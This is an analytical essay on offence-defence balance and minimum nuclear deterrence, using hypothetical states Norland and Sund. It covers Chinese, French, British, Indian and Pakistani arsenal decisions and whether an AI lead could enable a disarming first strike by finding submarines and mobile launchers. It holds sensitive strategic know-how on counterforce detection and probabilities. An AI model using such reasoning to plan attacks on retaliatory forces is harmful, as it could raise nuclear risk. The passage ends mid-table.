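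But a large country needs mobile forces just to cover its own territory, and those forces give it some ability to invade a small neighbour. Norland could adopt the most defensive army its size allows and still frighten Sund. Small states may therefore need allies, whose armies must be able to travel and perhaps retake lost ground, which also makes them better able to attack. A partial solution is for each ally to supply one component of a joint force, such as transport or aircraft carriers, so that no ally can use the whole force alone.

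According to *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, Soviet theorists in the early 1980s thought long-range precision weapons made a defensive counteroffensive almost impossible to distinguish from an attack. A defender could hit enemy troops while they were still assembling far behind the front, instead of waiting for them to strike. This helps the defender, but a neighbour can't know that the same missiles won't be used to start an invasion.

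Scholars also disagree about how much a defensive posture reveals about a state's intentions. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, contrasts "defensive realists", who think states may be able to infer a rival's intentions from its forces, with "offensive realists", who consider this hopeless because of the incentives that aggressors face. In 1988, one critic of non-offensive defence worried that the Soviet Union might return to its earlier behaviour. Science for Peace answered that rebuilding an offensive army would take the Soviet Union longer than NATO would need to adjust its defences. This is a good answer because Sund doesn't have to trust Norland if Sund will have time to react, but it depends on rearmament being slow and visible.

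### Nuclear weapons reverse the terms

Jervis thought that no one could defend a country against a large nuclear attack, but that a retaliatory force able to survive one had much the same effect as defence dominance. Both sides could have such a force at once, and it was fairly cheap. In 1978 the United States spent less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack on itself.

Nuclear deterrence, however, reverses the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". A missile aimed at cities is defensive in Jervis's sense, because its owner can credibly threaten to use it only in reply to an attack on itself or its closest allies. A shield over one's own cities is offensive, because it takes away the other side's ability to retaliate.

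Suppose Sund has 200 warheads and Norland builds 100 interceptors, each of which can stop one warhead. If Sund fires all its warheads, 100 get through, so the shield looks nearly useless. But if Norland attacks first and destroys half of Sund's warheads on the ground, the interceptors can stop the remaining 100. The shield is therefore worth most to Norland if it strikes first, so Sund has to fear it even if Norland built it only for protection.

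This reasoning was one of the motives for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended areas each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each area. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each. The exception for silos followed the same logic, because defending them raises *s*, the share of one's own force that survives, without reducing the damage the other side can do to one's cities.

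The ABM Treaty was a bargain between rough equals, either of which could have responded to the other's missile defences by building more missiles. A much weaker state has less to offer in such a bargain and less to threaten if the stronger one withdraws, as the United States did in 2002 to build wider missile defences.

Submarines are easier to classify. One side's missile submarines do not threaten the other's, so each side can build as many as it likes without forcing the other to respond. The threat to them comes from anti-submarine forces, which a state could in principle give up. Jervis thought this would be difficult because a state needs to study how to find submarines to know whether its own are safe, and may also need to protect its shipping from ordinary attack submarines.

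### Can anyone measure the balance?

A floor of 1/*m* is useful for planning only if someone can estimate *m*. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, which is *m* measured in money.

The advantage of defence over attack can be defined clearly enough, but estimates of it are unreliable even after a war. Early analyses of the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours concluded that cheap missiles had restored the advantage of defence, because a $20,000 missile could destroy a $500,000 tank. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis felt unable to reach a firm judgment.

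The historical record also fits the theory poorly. James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) compares two long periods. From 1648 to 1789 wars were frequent, costly and slow, which suggests that defence was strong. From 1815 to 1914 they were rarer, less costly and often settled by decisive battles, which suggests that offence was strong. If offensive advantage were the main cause of war, wars should have been more frequent in the second period. Fearon's explanation is that a stronger offence makes the result of a war less predictable, which may discourage cautious leaders from starting one.

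A model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* similarly finds that states are worst off when offence has a moderate advantage, because they must pay for large armies and any wars are also large. They are best off when defence has a strong advantage. A very strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be quick and relatively cheap.

These are serious objections to the claim that defence dominance always makes war less likely. They are much weaker objections to the claim that matters most to Sund, that a weaker state is harder to conquer when defence is strong. Even a quick war that does little damage is bad for the country that loses it. But the model suggests that a modest improvement in defence could leave states worse off if offence still had the advantage afterwards.

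### When both sides invest more

The derivation of the floor treated *m* as a constant. If three million dollars of attacking forces just defeat one million of defending forces, six million should just defeat two. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that there is no reason to assume this, because the ratio can change as both sides invest more, even without new technology.

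In their simplest model of an invasion, the front has *n* points where an attack could come. Sund doesn't know which ones Norland will choose, so it spreads its force *D* evenly. Norland concentrates on as many points as it can, but congestion limits the force it can usefully put at any one point to *M*. To break through, it needs more than *B* times the defenders there. At each point that Norland attacks with its full concentration, the force that gets through is

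*M* − *B* × *D* / *n*, or zero if this is negative

The table uses Garfinkel and Dafoe's illustrative values: ten points, at most one unit at each, and a required local advantage of two to one.

| Sund's force | Force that breaks through if Norland is equally strong | Force that breaks through if Norland is 2.5 times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
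| 5 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides invest more in their forces, the attacker benefits at first because it has more troops to send through gaps in the defence. Once the defender has enough troops to fill those gaps, further investment by both sides helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the Normandy landings of 1944 as an example of the first stage. Allied deception forced Germany to spread its troops over many possible landing sites, but with much larger armies on both sides, Germany might have been able to defend them all.

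The last row shows that once Sund has five units, Norland cannot break through even with fifty, because it has no room to use them. In general the threshold is *n* × *M* / *B*, which doesn't depend on Norland's strength, so a crowded front can turn the relative floor into an absolute one.

Sund should not rely on this too heavily. The model covers only one round of fighting, but a richer Norland could send wave after wave until the defenders ran out. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding more rounds would not change the basic pattern, but they have not studied this in depth. Norland could also use better technology to change *M* or *B*, or go around the front, as Germany went around the fortified Maginot Line in 1940.

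They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found and fixed it. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side finds some at random. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, it can expect 2.5, and if each finds all ten, it has none. AI can help both sides find more flaws, and has become much better at this since 2019, when human testers still regularly found ones that automated tools missed. But the calculation assumes that both sides improve together. If Norland's AI finds all ten flaws and Sund's finds four, Norland has six to use. New software also brings new flaws, so Sund would have to keep finding them faster than its programmers introduced them.

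Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. In a simple model, each missile fired at a warship faces two interceptors, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping it. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, so 2.5 would get through if 10 were fired and 25 if 100 were fired. Increasing missiles and interceptors in the same proportion therefore helps the attacker, and the defender can hardly fill the sky with interceptors without them getting in each other's way. If the same holds for nuclear missiles, it helps a state that needs to land a fixed number of warheads. But a rival rich enough to build four interceptors for each missile would let only about 6% through.

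### Drones and the war in Ukraine

Before invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia spent roughly ten times as much on its armed forces as Ukraine did, which put Ukraine far below a floor of one third. But Ukraine was far above that floor in troop numbers, since Russia sent fewer than 200,000 troops, about as many as Ukraine already had in uniform. Russia failed to take Kyiv, but Ukraine's survival is weak evidence for any particular value of *m* because the two measures give such different results, especially since other countries soon sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money. Being hard to conquer also did not prevent the invasion or the loss of a large part of Ukraine's territory.

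The war in Ukraine fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument about density better. In September 2022 Ukraine broke through a thinly held Russian line near Kharkiv and retook a large area within days. Russia then called up about 300,000 more men and built deep belts of mines and trenches in the south. When Ukraine attacked there in the summer of 2023, it gained little ground. The minefields may have mattered as much as the extra troops, so comparing the two attacks doesn't isolate the effect of density.

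Armed drone swarms were still speculative when Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote. They thought it plausible, but far from certain, that very large numbers of defending drones would eventually favour the defender. In Ukraine, cheap drones have made it dangerous to gather vehicles for an attack, because the other side quickly sees and hits them. In the invasion model, this lowers *M*, the force an attacker can usefully concentrate, and so the number of troops a defender needs. But drones also hit trenches and supply lines, and an attacker with many more of them can wear a defender down.

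Armies disagree about how long the defender's current advantage will last. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are building fixed defences along their borders with Russia and Belarus. General Pierre Schill, the French Army's chief of staff, predicted in 2024 that the dominance of drone swarms would pass and that armies built for manoeuvre would remain the right choice.

Some people hope to reduce the dangers of new technologies, including AI, by speeding up the defensive ones. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the simplest version of this "naive defensive acceleration" and argues that innovation alone does not easily produce defence dominance. The formula for the floor gives one reason. Suppose AI doubles the advantage of defence, so that *m* rises from 3 to 6, but an AI lead also triples Norland's strength while Sund's stays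 the same. Norland goes from 2.5 times Sund's strength to 7.5 times, which is more than the new *m*, so Sund is no longer safe.

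## What states with small arsenals did when threats changed

In the 1980s the Soviet Union had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads and China had a couple of hundred, yet Chinese leaders decided they had enough and stopped building. China started again about thirty years later and has since more than doubled its arsenal. Britain, France and Pakistan have also revised what they count as a minimum.

These decisions are useful evidence on whether the minimum force a state needs rises when its rivals get stronger, but a state can build more for two different reasons. An enemy may have learned to destroy or intercept more of its old force, in which case the minimum needed to do the same job has risen. Or the government may have given the force a new job, such as protecting allies, and the minimum for the old job may be unchanged.

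### How China decided it had enough

China decided to build nuclear weapons in 1955 because its leaders felt they had faced nuclear threats during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) traces what followed using Chinese-language sources. In 1957, Premier Zhou Enlai said that the Chinese force should not be large and that China was not racing the nuclear powers. Mao Zedong, like Bundy later, thought in terms of cities. He told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany.

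The missiles China built depended on whom its leaders feared. In 1965, when they feared both superpowers, they approved four types. The shortest-range type was meant to hit the Soviet Far East and American bases in South Korea and Taiwan, and the longest-range type was meant to hit the continental United States. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, the Soviet Union became the main enemy. China had a missile that could hit Soviet cities, and it rushed the warhead into production before testing it properly.

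By Zhang's account, Chinese leaders judged their force sufficient in the 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities. They then stopped building and stopped producing fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that warheads need. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986, but China did not follow, which is how a government would behave if it believed in an absolute floor.

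It is weaker evidence that the belief was correct. The Soviet Union was occupied with NATO and Afghanistan, and may not have wanted to attack China anyway. Also, the force was sufficient against only one enemy. China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was then a quasi-ally, so for about two decades China's safety from American attack depended mostly on good relations.

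### The build-up

In 2019 China had about 290 warheads, according to Zhang, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Choi (2026), in *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*, reports that SIPRI put the total at 620 in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimated about 600 in July 2026, with more in production. The two estimates are close, but they only weakly confirm each other because Kristensen and Korda also wrote SIPRI's.

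The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. If SIPRI is right that China added only 20 warheads in 2025, it would have to add about 95 a year after that to reach 1,000 by the start of 2030. This is a reason to treat the projection as uncertain, though one year's estimate is itself too uncertain to show that the build-up is slowing.

Since 2020 China has also built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. (Choi gives 775 "silos" as of January 2026, which probably includes mobile launchers.) The new fields hold about 100 missiles, some of which may now carry nuclear warheads. The empty silos could still be useful, because an attacker aiming two warheads at each missile would need 640 if it didn't know which silos were full, compared with 200 if it did.

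China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from their launchers. SIPRI thinks it may have had about 34 with operational forces in January 2026, up from 24 a year before. The Defense Department says China has also begun to build a launch-on-warning capability, which would let it fire its missiles after detecting an attack but before the attack arrived. Missiles in known silos would then be less likely to be destroyed before launch, but a false alarm could lead China to fire them, a risk that Burke wanted to avoid by using submarines.

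China's submarines are a weak point. In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile, the JL-2, over more than 7,200 kilometres. That range is enough to hit Alaska or Hawaii from waters near China, but not the other 48 states. The Pentagon estimates that a longer-range missile, the JL-3, has replaced the JL-2 on patrol. Zhang still counts the submarine force among the limits on what the build-up can achieve.

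### An old standard or a new ambition?

Zhang argues that China sized its new force by its old standard, a reliable capacity to strike back, but against a different adversary. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main threat, and they settled the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. Most of China's old missiles couldn't reach the United States, which also had missile defences and far better counterforce weapons than the Soviet Union had in the 1980s.

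The formula for a minimum force shows how large the effect could be. Suppose China wants ten warheads to land on American cities, and 100 of its warheads have the range. If a fifth survive an American first strike and half of the survivors get past the defences, ten land. If better American weapons cut the share that survives to a tenth and the share that gets past the defences to a quarter, only two or three land, and China needs 400 warheads to land ten again. These numbers are invented, but they show that a state can quadruple its arsenal without changing its goal.

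The Chinese government also maintains that nothing fundamental has changed. It repeated in a November 2025 white paper that it would never use nuclear weapons first or engage in an arms race. Defense Priorities, an American research institute, argued in 2022 that China's build-up was a significant change to minimum deterrence but not a bid for superiority. In its view, China wanted to secure its ability to retaliate and dispel any impression of American predominance, so that the United States could not coerce it over Taiwan.

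Many American officials think China wants much more. Schneider (2026) collects several of their statements in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*. President Trump said in October 2025 that China would be equal in nuclear weapons in five years. Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned that the United States could soon face two nuclear peers. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, said China was pursuing an arsenal close to the American and Russian ones. Others suspect that China wants to coerce its neighbours or fight a limited nuclear war.

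The suspicion about parity is the least convincing part of this. China would have to add over 600 warheads a year for five years, roughly its whole present arsenal each year, to match the American stockpile of about 3,700. The suspicion about coercion is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on numbers in the same way.

Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises an essay by Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment. Zhao attributes the build-up largely to a belief that China's perceived weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and says the broader aim was to undermine American confidence in its own dominance. This explanation fits neither side's account very well. If he is right, the formula leaves out much of what China was trying to achieve. A state arming to impress a rival probably needs more warheads if the rival has more,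 even if its own ability to retaliate is secure.

*Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao 2026) also explains why each government is so sure that the other is the aggressive one. Chinese analysts judge a nuclear strategy by whether the state would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it hopes to win a nuclear war. They think China passes both tests and the United States fails them. Official American policy allows first use in extreme circumstances and includes "damage limitation", which means limiting an enemy's retaliation to reduce the harm to the United States. Chinese analysts became even more suspicious because American scholars debated whether the United States could disarm its rivals, as in the debate that Lieber and Press began.

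American strategists, by contrast, assume that any nuclear power will make nuclear threats when it would gain by them, so they expect China to threaten escalation if it is losing a conventional war. They see damage limitation as a sensible use of superior forces and deny that it amounts to planning for nuclear war. But to Beijing, a programme to limit Chinese retaliation looks much the same whether or not the United States intends to attack first.

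Both governments can therefore sincerely believe they are only responding to the other. If American planners treat each new Chinese silo as a target, they have a reason to want more warheads. Chinese planners must then assume that a heavier attack is possible and that fewer of their missiles would survive it. Zhao thinks this competition could become open-ended without either side intending it.

Zhang's account seems to me the best explanation of why the build-up began. It explains both the long pause and the growth, which a simple desire for parity does not. But a government that changes its mind about who its enemy is can also change other views, so Zhang's evidence about the standard of the 1980s is less useful for predicting where the build-up will stop.

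### What would tell the readings apart

Logan and Saunders (2023), in *Discerning the Drivers of China’s Nuclear Force Development*, made the most systematic attempt to settle the matter. They worked out what China's forces and behaviour should look like under six possible motives, then compared the predictions with Chinese sources and open data. They found strong evidence for three motives:

- a secure ability to retaliate
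- a "nuclear shield", which would also deter the United States from intervening with conventional forces or limited nuclear strikes, particularly in a war over Taiwan
- great-power status

They found weak support for bargaining between Chinese agencies as an explanation, and least support for battlefield nuclear use and for nuclear superiority.

The nuclear shield falls between the two readings. China would need the same survivable missiles for it as for simple retaliation, but would use them to give its army more freedom near Taiwan. This is the problem of Norland and the border province seen from the other side. Counting missiles cannot resolve it, but some other observations would be more informative.

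| Observation | If China wants only to be sure of retaliating | If China wants parity or coercive power |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the arsenal in the 2030s | Levels off well below the American total | Keeps rising towards it |
| Response if the United States limits its missile defences | Building slows | Building continues |
| Low-yield weapons for battlefield use | Few or none | A substantial number |
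| Conduct in a crisis over Taiwan | No nuclear threats unless China faces a nuclear one | Nuclear threats to keep the United States out |

We would not learn much from China passing 1,000 warheads, because it could need that many under either reading. We would learn more if it deployed low-yield weapons, since they add little to a threat against cities. Logan and Saunders think that deploying them would mark a significant shift in Chinese thinking. American restraint would be the most direct test, and Zhang predicts that the size of the build-up will depend heavily on American missile defences and counterforce. But in January 2025 Trump announced the Golden Dome, a large expansion of American air and missile defences. China made its main decisions about a decade earlier, so the Golden Dome can't have started the build-up, though it could well enlarge it.

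Official statements are of limited help in understanding China's nuclear strategy. According to Semafor's summary, Zhao believes many senior Chinese officials and experts don't know it themselves. The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China’s Nuclear Modernization Program* also concludes that the visible changes don't clearly show what arsenal China wants or why.

### The end of New START

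New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. When it expired in February 2026, both became free to load stored warheads onto existing missiles. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the two main obstacles to extending the treaty were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that China's build-up had made the American arsenal insufficient.

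China was never a party to the treaty, but it benefited from the limit on American forces. If China expanded its arsenal partly because it feared an American first strike, the expansion helped remove a limit on the forces it feared.

A replacement that included China would have to deal with the difference in arsenal size. Logan and Saunders expect China to resist any agreement that fixes it in an inferior position or makes its forces easier to destroy. Zhao (2024) reported in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese officials have also insisted on improving political relations first. Zhang (2026) argued in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* that the three presidents' meeting planned for 19 November 2026 could be the start of a three-way agreement between China, the United States and Russia. Zhao had written in September that there was little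 prospect of one soon.

### France and Britain

On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in France's warheads, the first since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. France had kept fewer than 300 since 2008, about half its Cold War maximum. It will no longer publish the number of warheads it has, so outsiders may not learn how large the increase is.

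Macron kept the idea of sufficiency. In Macron (2026), *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, he said France needed no symmetry with other arsenals, only the certainty of doing damage from which an attacker would not recover. He justified the increase in France's arsenal by citing improved enemy defences, new regional powers, proliferation and the possibility that adversaries might act together. Better defences reduce the share of French warheads that would get through, and facing several adversaries at once increases the number that must get through, as it does for the United States. Macron did not suggest that French submarines had become easier to find, and France still keeps at least one at sea at all times.

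In the same speech, Macron introduced "forward deterrence", under which allies can join French nuclear exercises and France can temporarily base nuclear-capable aircraft on their territory. Britain, Germany, Poland and five other countries had agreed to take part in talks. The French president alone would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Macron ruled out a guarantee in the strict sense.

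Perry World House presents the larger arsenal and forward deterrence together, as a plan to strengthen the security of other European states. Macron presented them separately, explaining the extra warheads before he discussed allies. The concern for allies is not entirely new. Fayet (2026) notes in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen* that France has recognised since 1972 that events beyond its territory can affect its vital interests. Still, the two policies are hard to separate completely. Spreading aircraft across Europe would reassure allies, but Macron also valued it because it would make the aircraft harder to attack.

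Britain's minimum has moved in both directions. It had more than 400 warheads in the 1970s. Freedman (2021), in *The UK Nuclear Warhead Stockpile*, describes how governments of both parties then cut the number, always aiming for the lowest level that would still deter. They reduced the maximum load of each new submarine from 96 warheads to 48 in 1998 and to 40 in 2010. The 2010 government also planned to lower the stockpile ceiling from 225 to 180 by the mid-2020s.

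In 2021 the British government raised its warhead ceiling to 260 instead of lowering it as planned. In its *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021*, it blamed "technological and doctrinal threats" but still called the force a "minimum" deterrent. The new ceiling was 44% above the planned one but only about 15% above the existing one, and Britain did not have to reach it. Reif and Bugos (2021), in *UK to Increase Cap on Nuclear Warhead Stockpile*, gave an estimate of about 195 warheads at the time, and Kristensen and Korda put the stockpile at 225 in January 2026.

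Ben Wallace, then the defence secretary, said the change was a response to Russia's investment in missile defence. His argument is sound up to a point. If defences stop a quarter of the 40 warheads on a submarine, 30 get through. If they stop half, the submarine needs 60 warheads to get 30 through. Britain's next submarines will have eight missile tubes, and each missile can carry up to eight warheads, so 60 would just fit.

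Britain never reached its target of 180 warheads, and Freedman thinks the simplest explanation for dropping it is that dismantling the warheads had proved difficult or expensive. FAS's *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* adds that the extra warheads would most likely come from retired ones that Britain had not yet made unusable. Freedman also discusses limited nuclear strikes connected to a land battle. This role was not new in 2021, since Britain had given it to its submarines in 1998. A submarine that has fired one missile for this purpose has fewer left for retaliation and may have given away its position.

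### India and Pakistan

India has described its aim as a "credible minimum deterrent" since it published a draft doctrine in 1999. It also promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but its promise is weaker than the one China has made since 1964. In 2003, India kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack. CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* contrasts India's conditions with China's pledge.

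India's minimum deterrent has to work against two very different rivals. Short- and medium-range missiles can reach Pakistan, but India needed much longer-range ones to reach the large cities of eastern China. The Agni-V, first tested in 2012, can do this. The growth of India's arsenal resembles that of China's after 2011, since in both cases a force built for one enemy was of little use against another. Improvements in American forces could therefore have effects far from the United States. If China responds with better missile defences and more accurate missiles, India may need more warheads to deter China, and Pakistan may then feel less safe from India.

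Pakistan is the clearest case of a state giving its arsenal a new task. In 2011 it tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of only about 60 kilometres, and by 2013 it was calling its policy "full spectrum deterrence". Pakistani officials wanted to deter an Indian plan for quick, limited invasions, known as Cold Start, which they feared India might carry out without expecting a nuclear reply. They did not argue that India had become able to destroy or intercept Pakistan's existing weapons. They still describe the policy as consistent with a credible minimum, but "minimum" means something different here. Ten surviving warheads might be enough to threaten ten cities however large India's army is, but the number needed to stop armoured columns depends on how many columns India can send.

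Pakistan's arsenal is still nearly as large as that of India, its much richer neighbour. In May 2025 the two countries fought for several days, and Indian aircraft and missiles struck targets deep inside Pakistan. Full spectrum deterrence did not prevent those strikes. It may have helped prevent a ground invasion, which Pakistan designed its short-range missiles to stop, but India may not have planned one.

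## Whether AI would let a stronger state find, disable or intercept retaliatory forces

A minimum nuclear force depends on the share of its warheads that survive an attack and the share of the survivors that get through, neither of which its owner fully controls. Suppose Norland has a large AI lead over Sund and uses it to lower both shares. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, distinguish three ways of disarming a nuclear state. Norland could destroy all of Sund's weapons at once, cut the command networks that carry the order to retaliate, or intercept the missiles that Sund launches.

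In the formula for a minimum force, destroying weapons lowers *s* and interception lowers *p*. Cutting the networks leaves the weapons intact but stops anyone from firing them, so it has the same effect as a low *s* until the networks are restored.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that AI will make any of this possible soon. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the fullest case that it could. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he imagines a mid-2030s in which one country is well ahead in AI that can do most engineering work. His longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, goes through the technologies one by one. He argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach because the necessary satellites, drones and interceptors cost too much, not because physics forbids it. Most specialists disagree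 with him on this point about submarines.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks nearly all light and radio waves, so radar, which works well against ships and aircraft, is of little use against submarines, and navies mostly have to listen for them. This is difficult because only low-pitched sound travels far under water, the ocean distorts it on the way, and designers make submarines quieter than the background noise. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide with each other.

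Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, and thinks they will remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years. One of his two reasons is that no algorithm can get unlimited information out of noisy data. A system sensitive enough to catch faint signals will also raise false alarms. Suppose Norland divides an ocean into 10,000 squares, ten of which each contain one of Sund's submarines. If its system flags 90% of the occupied squares and 1% of the empty ones, it will flag 9 squares with submarines and about 100 without. Making the system stricter would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more submarines. Sund can also cause more false alarms with jamming and decoys.

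His other reason is that the same sensors work better for the defender. A country can install and maintain underwater microphones and drones much more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean, and can use them to detect attack submarines hunting for its missile submarines. This helps Russia and China, which keep their missile submarines in defended waters close to home. American missile submarines rely instead on hiding in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean.

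Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, concludes even more firmly that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. Passive sonar listens without making any sound, and AI improves it incrementally.

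Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), a September report by Bruce Jones and David Victor, finds that the laws of physics "for now" keep the seas far from transparent. Much of the problem is communication. Above water, AI is powerful partly because it can link thousands of sensors and weapons into a "kill web". Jones and Victor think underwater physics sharply limits such webs, according to a news summary, *Brookings Report Questions AI's Undersea Edge, Warns of German Political Shift* (2026). Jones also told O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that physics limits how far, how fast and how much anyone can communicate with underwater drones. A drone that detects a submarine but can't report it is not much use to a commander who has to attack every submarine at the same time.

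The ocean may be getting slightly harder to search. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is reducing the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied.

Pimpale proposes finding submarines with satellites, then using drones to follow them by sound. In some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a surface wake that satellite radar can detect, even at night or through cloud. Satellites with lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, could detect even a stationary submarine within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Pimpale thinks a country with a large enough AI lead could build this whole system in two to four years.

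Pimpale acknowledges that none of these methods is decisive alone and that neither radar nor lidar works through sea ice. Wakes are faint unless the submarine is shallow or fast, and a missile submarine on patrol can usually stay deep and slow. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it from ten times as far away takes a detector a thousand times as sensitive. Pimpale cites a Chinese magnetic detector with a range of 6 kilometres. Each one would cover about 113 square kilometres, so watching 30 million square kilometres of ocean at once would take about 265,000 of them.

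Others are more worried about drones. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* says drones that can track American missile submarines are a matter of "when", not "if". It points out that a submarine has trouble hearing a small, slow drone, and that searching for one with active sonar, which sends out sound, gives away the submarine's own position. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, warned that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". But development has been slow so far. O'Connor reports that Orca, a very large American underwater drone, is about five years late, and that a second one, Manta Ray, is a decade from being operational.

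Sanchez and Stefanick make the stronger argument about submarines in the deep ocean. Pimpale's argument depends on several weak detection methods working together over an enormous area, and Sanchez examined the main ones and found that most add nothing. The case is less clear for submarines that stay in shallow seas near home. Norland would already know roughly where to look, and a weak Sund might not have the navy to keep out Norland's drones and attack submarines.

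### When the United States could follow Soviet submarines

Missile submarines have not always been well hidden. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarine-launched missiles had a short range, so the boats had to cross much of the Atlantic to threaten American cities. Most passed through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy listened with a network of fixed underwater microphones, then sent aircraft and attack submarines to locate them more exactly. Soviet submarines were also noisier than American ones.

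By the 1980s, longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay in defended waters near the coast, which analysts call "bastions". American attack submarines followed them in, helped by microphones towed behind ships and by taps on Soviet communication cables. Pimpale quotes the commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, who recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". In its 1986 Maritime Strategy, the US Navy stated openly that American submarines would attack Soviet missile submarines in their bastions during a war.

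Norland could take some encouragement from the fact that a lead in quiet submarines and good microphones was enough to expose much of a rival superpower's fleet for years. Burke was right in 1961 that the Soviet Union could not find American submarines, but that did not mean every country's submarines were safe from detection.

But Winter-Levy thinks the United States could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal in a first strike, because it also included many missiles on land. The advantage also faded as submarines became quieter and the American attack submarine fleet shrank from 96 boats in 1985 to 50 in 2022. In 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer said that the United States could not count on finding even China's missile submarines in a crisis, though they are noisier than Russia's.

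### Missiles on trucks

Russia and China also put long-range missiles on large trucks, which survive by moving and hiding. These launchers are much easier to observe than submarines because they are big metal objects on roads, where satellites can see them.

AI is well suited to this search. Satellites and other sensors already collect more data than human analysts can examine, and there are plenty of pictures of the launchers to train on because governments display them in parades. Pimpale reports that radar satellites now pass over a given area about every 30 minutes, and that the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a much denser network in 2028. In 30 minutes, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour can get up to 30 kilometres away, so the search area is about 2,800 square kilometres if the truck can drive in any direction. If the gap were five minutes, the truck could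 get only 5 kilometres away, and the search area would be about 79 square kilometres, 36 times smaller.

Sund can protect its launchers cheaply and simply by putting netting over roads, building decoy trucks, and moving the launchers at night or under cloud. Metal mesh hides a truck from radar, and cloth over the mesh hides it from cameras. None of this requires AI as good as Norland's. Pimpale agrees that a defender could put most of these measures in place within months, which is why he thinks an attacker would want to keep its new satellites' abilities secret. He adds that if a defender must keep hiding its trucks in covered roads and tunnels, its missile force becomes expensive and more or less fixed in place, which mobile missiles were meant to avoid.

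The larger weakness, which has little to do with AI, is that mobile launchers may be in garrison when an attack comes. In peacetime Russia and China keep most of theirs at known garrisons, where an attacker would not have to search for them. Sund could disperse its launchers permanently, but nuclear weapons would then be on the roads every day, with more risk of accidents and theft.

Mobile missiles are therefore a good backup to another way of hiding retaliatory forces, but a poor choice on their own. If I were advising Sund, I would worry much more about a surprise attack on the garrisons than about image recognition.

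### Finding everything at once

Norland has to find nearly all of Sund's weapons at the same time, because Sund can retaliate with any it misses. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, twenty times the number Bundy thought would be a disaster beyond history.

Suppose Sund has 12 hidden targets and Norland has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, Norland has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of finding all 12. If Norland improves to 99% for each target, its chance of finding them all rises to 89%, still leaving about a one-in-nine chance that it misses at least one.

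| Chance of finding each target | Chance of finding all 4 | Chance of finding all 12 | Chance of finding all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
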